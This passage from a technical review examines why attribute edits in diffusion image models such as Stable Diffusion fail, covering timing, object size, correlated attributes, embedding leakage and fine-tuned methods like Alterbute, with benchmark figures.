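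| Colour of hair or objects | Failure (hair) | Not tested | Success (dresses, cats' eyes) | Success (objects) | Success |
| Shape or kind of object | Not tested | Not tested | Success (car to truck, cat to fox) | Partial (size) | Partial |
| Pose | Not tested | Partial | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Removing an object | Failure | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The columns rest on different standards of evidence. Haas and colleagues measured the side effects of their h-space edits with CLIP, while most entries for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 rely on example pictures, so a "partial" in one column may be as clean as a "success" in another. The table leaves out DisDiff, whose clearest factors are in synthetic scenes, and DEADiff, which copies a style from a reference picture instead of editing an existing one.

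Four explanations for the failures recur in the literature. None of them covers every case.

### When the model settles the attribute

Some edits don't work if they start too late in denoising. Dalva and Yanardag had to apply the eyeglasses vector between 0.9T and 0.8T (around steps 5 to 10 of 50), instead of from their usual 0.5T, because eyeglasses change the coarse structure of the picture. Edits that started this early also changed more of the rest of the picture.

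This may explain some of the failures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For pictures of people, Wu and colleagues initially set the mixing weights to 0 for timesteps from 0.8T upwards, so before training, the word "hat" has no influence during the steps in which glasses have to appear. Training can raise these weights, but the loss that penalises changes to the picture discourages this. Wu and colleagues did not test whether giving the word influence earlier would make the hat edits work.

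Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measured this timing for many more attributes. They began a picture with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched at some timestep to "a realistic photo of an old person", and had a vision-language model check whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this for every timestep and many random seeds to estimate the probability that an attribute introduced at a given timestep still appears. They tested about 800 descriptions in five frozen models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev.

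The order was similar in all five. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added earliest, and the window for adding them closed abruptly. Age and gender settled in the middle of generation. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added very early. Models trained by flow matching, such as Flux, generally settled an attribute sooner than the older diffusion models, so a timestep that works in Stable Diffusion 1.5 cannot simply be copied to them.

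Style and weather settle early, yet they are among the easiest attributes to change in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so early settling alone does not make an attribute uncontrollable. Early attributes are probably controllable when an early intervention doesn't disrupt what the edit has to preserve. Adding snow to a church works if the building keeps its outline, which the model settles in the first few steps. Adding a hat to a man works only if he is still the same man, and the features that identify him form at the same time as the hat.

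The right moment also varies from picture to picture. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* reports that objects usually form first, then the relations between them, then attributes, but that this sequence stretches or shifts with the prompt, the resolution and the random seed.

That paper (2025) uses one timestep per model, the point after which the cross-attention outputs hardly change, because searching for the best timestep for every picture would take too much computation.

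The timing results provide little evidence about removing attributes. Sammani and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, switching from the prompt that names the attribute to the neutral one. The results were less stable and harder to interpret than those for adding an attribute, so they did not use them as their main measure.

### How small the affected area is

Wu and colleagues blame their failures mainly on small objects. *SOEDiff* (2024), a study of edits to very small areas, gives two reasons why such edits are hard: small objects are rare in the data used to train editing models, and cross-attention maps shrink in the deeper layers of the network.

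The second reason is that the coarser cross-attention grids cannot isolate small objects. For a 512×512 image, the grids in Stable Diffusion 1.4 range from 64×64 cells down to 8×8. An earring 20 pixels wide spans two and a half cells on the finest grid but less than a third of a cell on the coarsest, where each cell is 64 pixels wide. Voynov and colleagues found that the coarse layers largely determine which object appears, so in the layers that matter most for adding an earring, any change to the cell containing it also affects the ear and the cheek.

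Lipstick and moustaches are small too, yet Dalva and Yanardag added both in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same grids. Their training photographs were aligned close-up portraits, in which a mouth is much larger than an earring. Lipstick is also mostly a change of colour, which the fine layers handle. Even so, lipstick was the weakest of the five edits they scored.

An edit can be local and still work. Wu and colleagues added a rainbow, foothills and cherry blossom, each of which covers a large part of the picture but not all of it. Changing hair colour failed, even though hair covers much of a portrait. Small size is therefore a plausible explanation for the failures with earrings and cake toppings, but a poor one for hair colour.

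Later methods suggest that the limit is not absolute. *Towards Small Object Editing* (2024) builds a benchmark of 4,000 small objects from two photograph collections and proposes a method that requires no training. It sharpens the cross-attention maps, with separate adjustments for the object and its surroundings, so that the words affect the right part of the image. If this helps, part of the problem is misplaced attention rather than an inability to draw the object. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a learned control to add make-up and hats, and reports its clearest advantage over earlier sliders when it combines several edits, such as a smile, make-up, a hat and old age.

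### Attributes that go together in the training data

When small edits failed in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they usually changed too much of the picture. Adding a topping altered the style of the cake, and adding an accessory altered the person's identity. Wu and colleagues describe these as correlated attributes. Earlier experiments produced the same pattern in models with and without a text encoder. Adding glasses made people older, and adding a beard turned women into men.

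*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SEAM-BENCH to measure how widespread such side effects are. It contains 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in a single attribute, such as a blue and a red bicycle in front of the same brick wall. The pairs cover 12 kinds of edit, including colour, size, material, age, gender, sitting or standing, and day or night. The model generates an image from the first description, then starts again from the same noise with the second.

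A vision-language model, Gemma 3, then answers yes-or-no questions about both pictures. Some questions are about the edit, such as whether the bicycle is red and whether it is no longer blue. Between 7 and 13 others are about details that should stay the same, such as the wall. The preservation error is the average change in Gemma's confidence on these questions. If its confidence that there is a brick wall falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the change for that question is 0.4.

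Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 316 starting pictures, and only the 240 that matched their descriptions were counted. The unmodified model made the requested change in 80.4% of these, and the subject disappeared in 6.2%. Unrelated details changed about as much in successful edits as they did overall, with preservation errors of 0.223 and 0.225.

The test is harsh on the frozen model, however. It uses the new prompt from the first step, the same procedure that produced a different person in Wu and colleagues' smile experiment. Its sampler also adds fresh noise at every step, so some details would change even if the prompt stayed the same. The benchmark does not report how many. Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the original picture's attention maps, lowered the error to 0.165 but made the requested change less often (73.8%).

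Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, TrailMix, leaves the weights frozen. It runs four attempts in parallel, has a second vision-language model judge quick previews of each, and copies the promising ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the success rate to 92.5%, but the preservation error barely changed (0.217). This is unsurprising, since the judge scores only the requested change.

A separate set of 192 edits in the benchmark tests correlations directly. Half move a picture towards a stereotype and half away from it. The stereotypes concern the gender or age of people in certain occupations, the gender of someone laying bricks, and objects such as red fire extinguishers and striped deck chairs.

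| Model and method | Edits towards the stereotype that succeeded | Edits against it that succeeded | Gap in scenes valid for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 89.4% | 78.8% | 5.3 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TrailMix | 90.9% | 83.8% | −1.8 points |
| SDXL, unmodified | 89.2% | 76.7% | 4.3 points |
| SDXL, TrailMix | 95.9% | 90.0% | −1.4 points |

Edits against a stereotype succeeded less often in both unmodified models, but the first two columns of percentages come from different sets of scenes. In the scenes where both directions were possible (57 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 69 for SDXL), the gap shrinks by half or more, to three pictures in each model. This is weak evidence that the models are harder to edit in one direction than the other.

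The check on the starting pictures gives a stronger hint. An edit towards a stereotype has to start from a picture that goes against it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew 66 of these 96 pictures correctly, compared with 80 of the 96 stereotypical ones, and SDXL drew 74 and 90. The shared scenes are limited to those in which the model could already draw the unusual version, so the gap measured on them probably understates the effect.

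These results partly support the explanation from correlations. They show that unusual combinations are harder to produce, but they cover only whether the requested change happened, not what else changed. The main benchmark measures these other changes, but Gourabathina and colleagues pool all 12 kinds of edit, so it doesn't show whether changing someone's age alters the rest of a picture more than changing the colour of a bicycle.

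### Words that reach the wrong object

Even when the model draws the right attribute, it may put it in the wrong place. Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, using a photograph of yellow, red and green peppers. They asked for the yellow pepper to become a red pumpkin and the red one a golden apple. The green pepper, which the prompt did not mention, became a golden pumpkin, and the apple came out a mixture of red and gold and looked like a pumpkin.

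They trace the problem to CLIP's end tokens. In "a red diamond and a golden apple", each end token carries red, diamond, golden and apple together, and it can act on any part of the picture. Their evidence comes from removing other possible causes in turn:

- Encoding each object's phrase separately keeps "red" out of the vector for "apple", but attributes still reached the wrong regions.
- Restricting each phrase to its own region with a mask put the objects in the right places, but the apple still acquired diamond-like decoration.
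- Taking the end tokens from a prompt without adjectives, "a diamond and an apple", removes the colours but leaves both objects mixed.
- Replacing the end tokens with zeros, or with those of an empty prompt, badly damaged the picture.

The last result means that the model depends on these tokens and cannot simply do without them. Mun and colleagues instead encode each object's phrase with its own end tokens, and use a segmentation model to apply each set only within that object's outline. At every step they also copy the noisy version of the original photograph back into the background:

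x̃_t = m · x_t(original) + (1 − m) · x_t(edited)

where m is 1 in the background and 0 in the regions to edit. They report large reductions in leakage without training anything. But the mask, not the model, keeps the background unchanged, and they consider edits of at most three objects.

This explanation works best for pictures with several objects. It may also apply to the cake, where a word for the topping could affect the whole cake, but it does not explain why adding a hat to the prompt for a portrait of one person changes that person's identity. It also does not directly apply to models that use T5, which builds its text embedding differently.

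### What fine-tuning adds

Alterbute uses supervised training to control attributes that frozen models handle unevenly. Ideally, it would train on pairs of photographs that show the same object in the same scene with, say, only the colour changed. Such pairs hardly exist, so Reiss and colleagues let the scene vary as well. They used Google's Gemini model to find objects with a specific product name, such as "Porsche 911 Carrera", in a public collection of about nine million photographs. This gave them nearly 70,000 groups of objects that share an identity but differ in colour, material and surroundings.

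In training, the model denoises a target picture given three inputs: one object from a group as a reference; a text that lists the target's colour, texture, material and shape; and the target's background with the object cut out. To edit a photograph, the user supplies the photograph's own object as the reference and its own background, and names one attribute to change. The background stays the same because the user supplies it, as in Mun and colleagues' method. The training adds the ability to change one property of the object while keeping the others.

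In a user study covering 100 edits of 30 objects, 166 people compared Alterbute's results with those of seven other methods. They preferred Alterbute in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the other method. The largest margin was over FlowEdit, which edits with an unmodified Flux model, and the smallest was over Diptych, which also builds on a pre-trained Flux. Flux is newer than SDXL, the model Alterbute starts from, so Alterbute's training made up for its older generator. The study did not include the frozen methods in the table above.

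| Attribute | Comparisons in which people preferred Alterbute |
|---|---|
| Colour | 78.6% |
| Texture | 80.1% |
| Material | 82.7% |
| Shape | 88.2% |

The figure for shape is probably high because the other methods handle shape badly, as Reiss and colleagues suggest, not because shape is easy to control. Alterbute sometimes produced unrealistic or unintended shapes for rigid objects. When vision-language models compared it with two newer editing systems, it won about 60% of comparisons with FLUX.1 Kontext and did about as well as Qwen's image editor.

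The choice of training pairs mattered a great deal. A model trained with the target picture as its own reference did not learn to change attributes. A model trained on objects grouped by visual similarity instead of product name tended to ignore the prompt, because the objects in a group varied too little or were not the same thing. Product names supplied a definition of identity that the frozen SDXL did not have. By that definition, a Porsche 911 is the same object in red or blue, but perhaps not with a different outline.

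There is no such convenient definition for people. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) trains an encoder to extract one named attribute from a picture, but when it extracted Vincent van Gogh's identity, it usually included his hairstyle too. More training examples of hairstyles might reduce this, but the paper leaves open whether identity and hairstyle can ever be fully separated, since hairstyle may be part of what makes a person recognisable.
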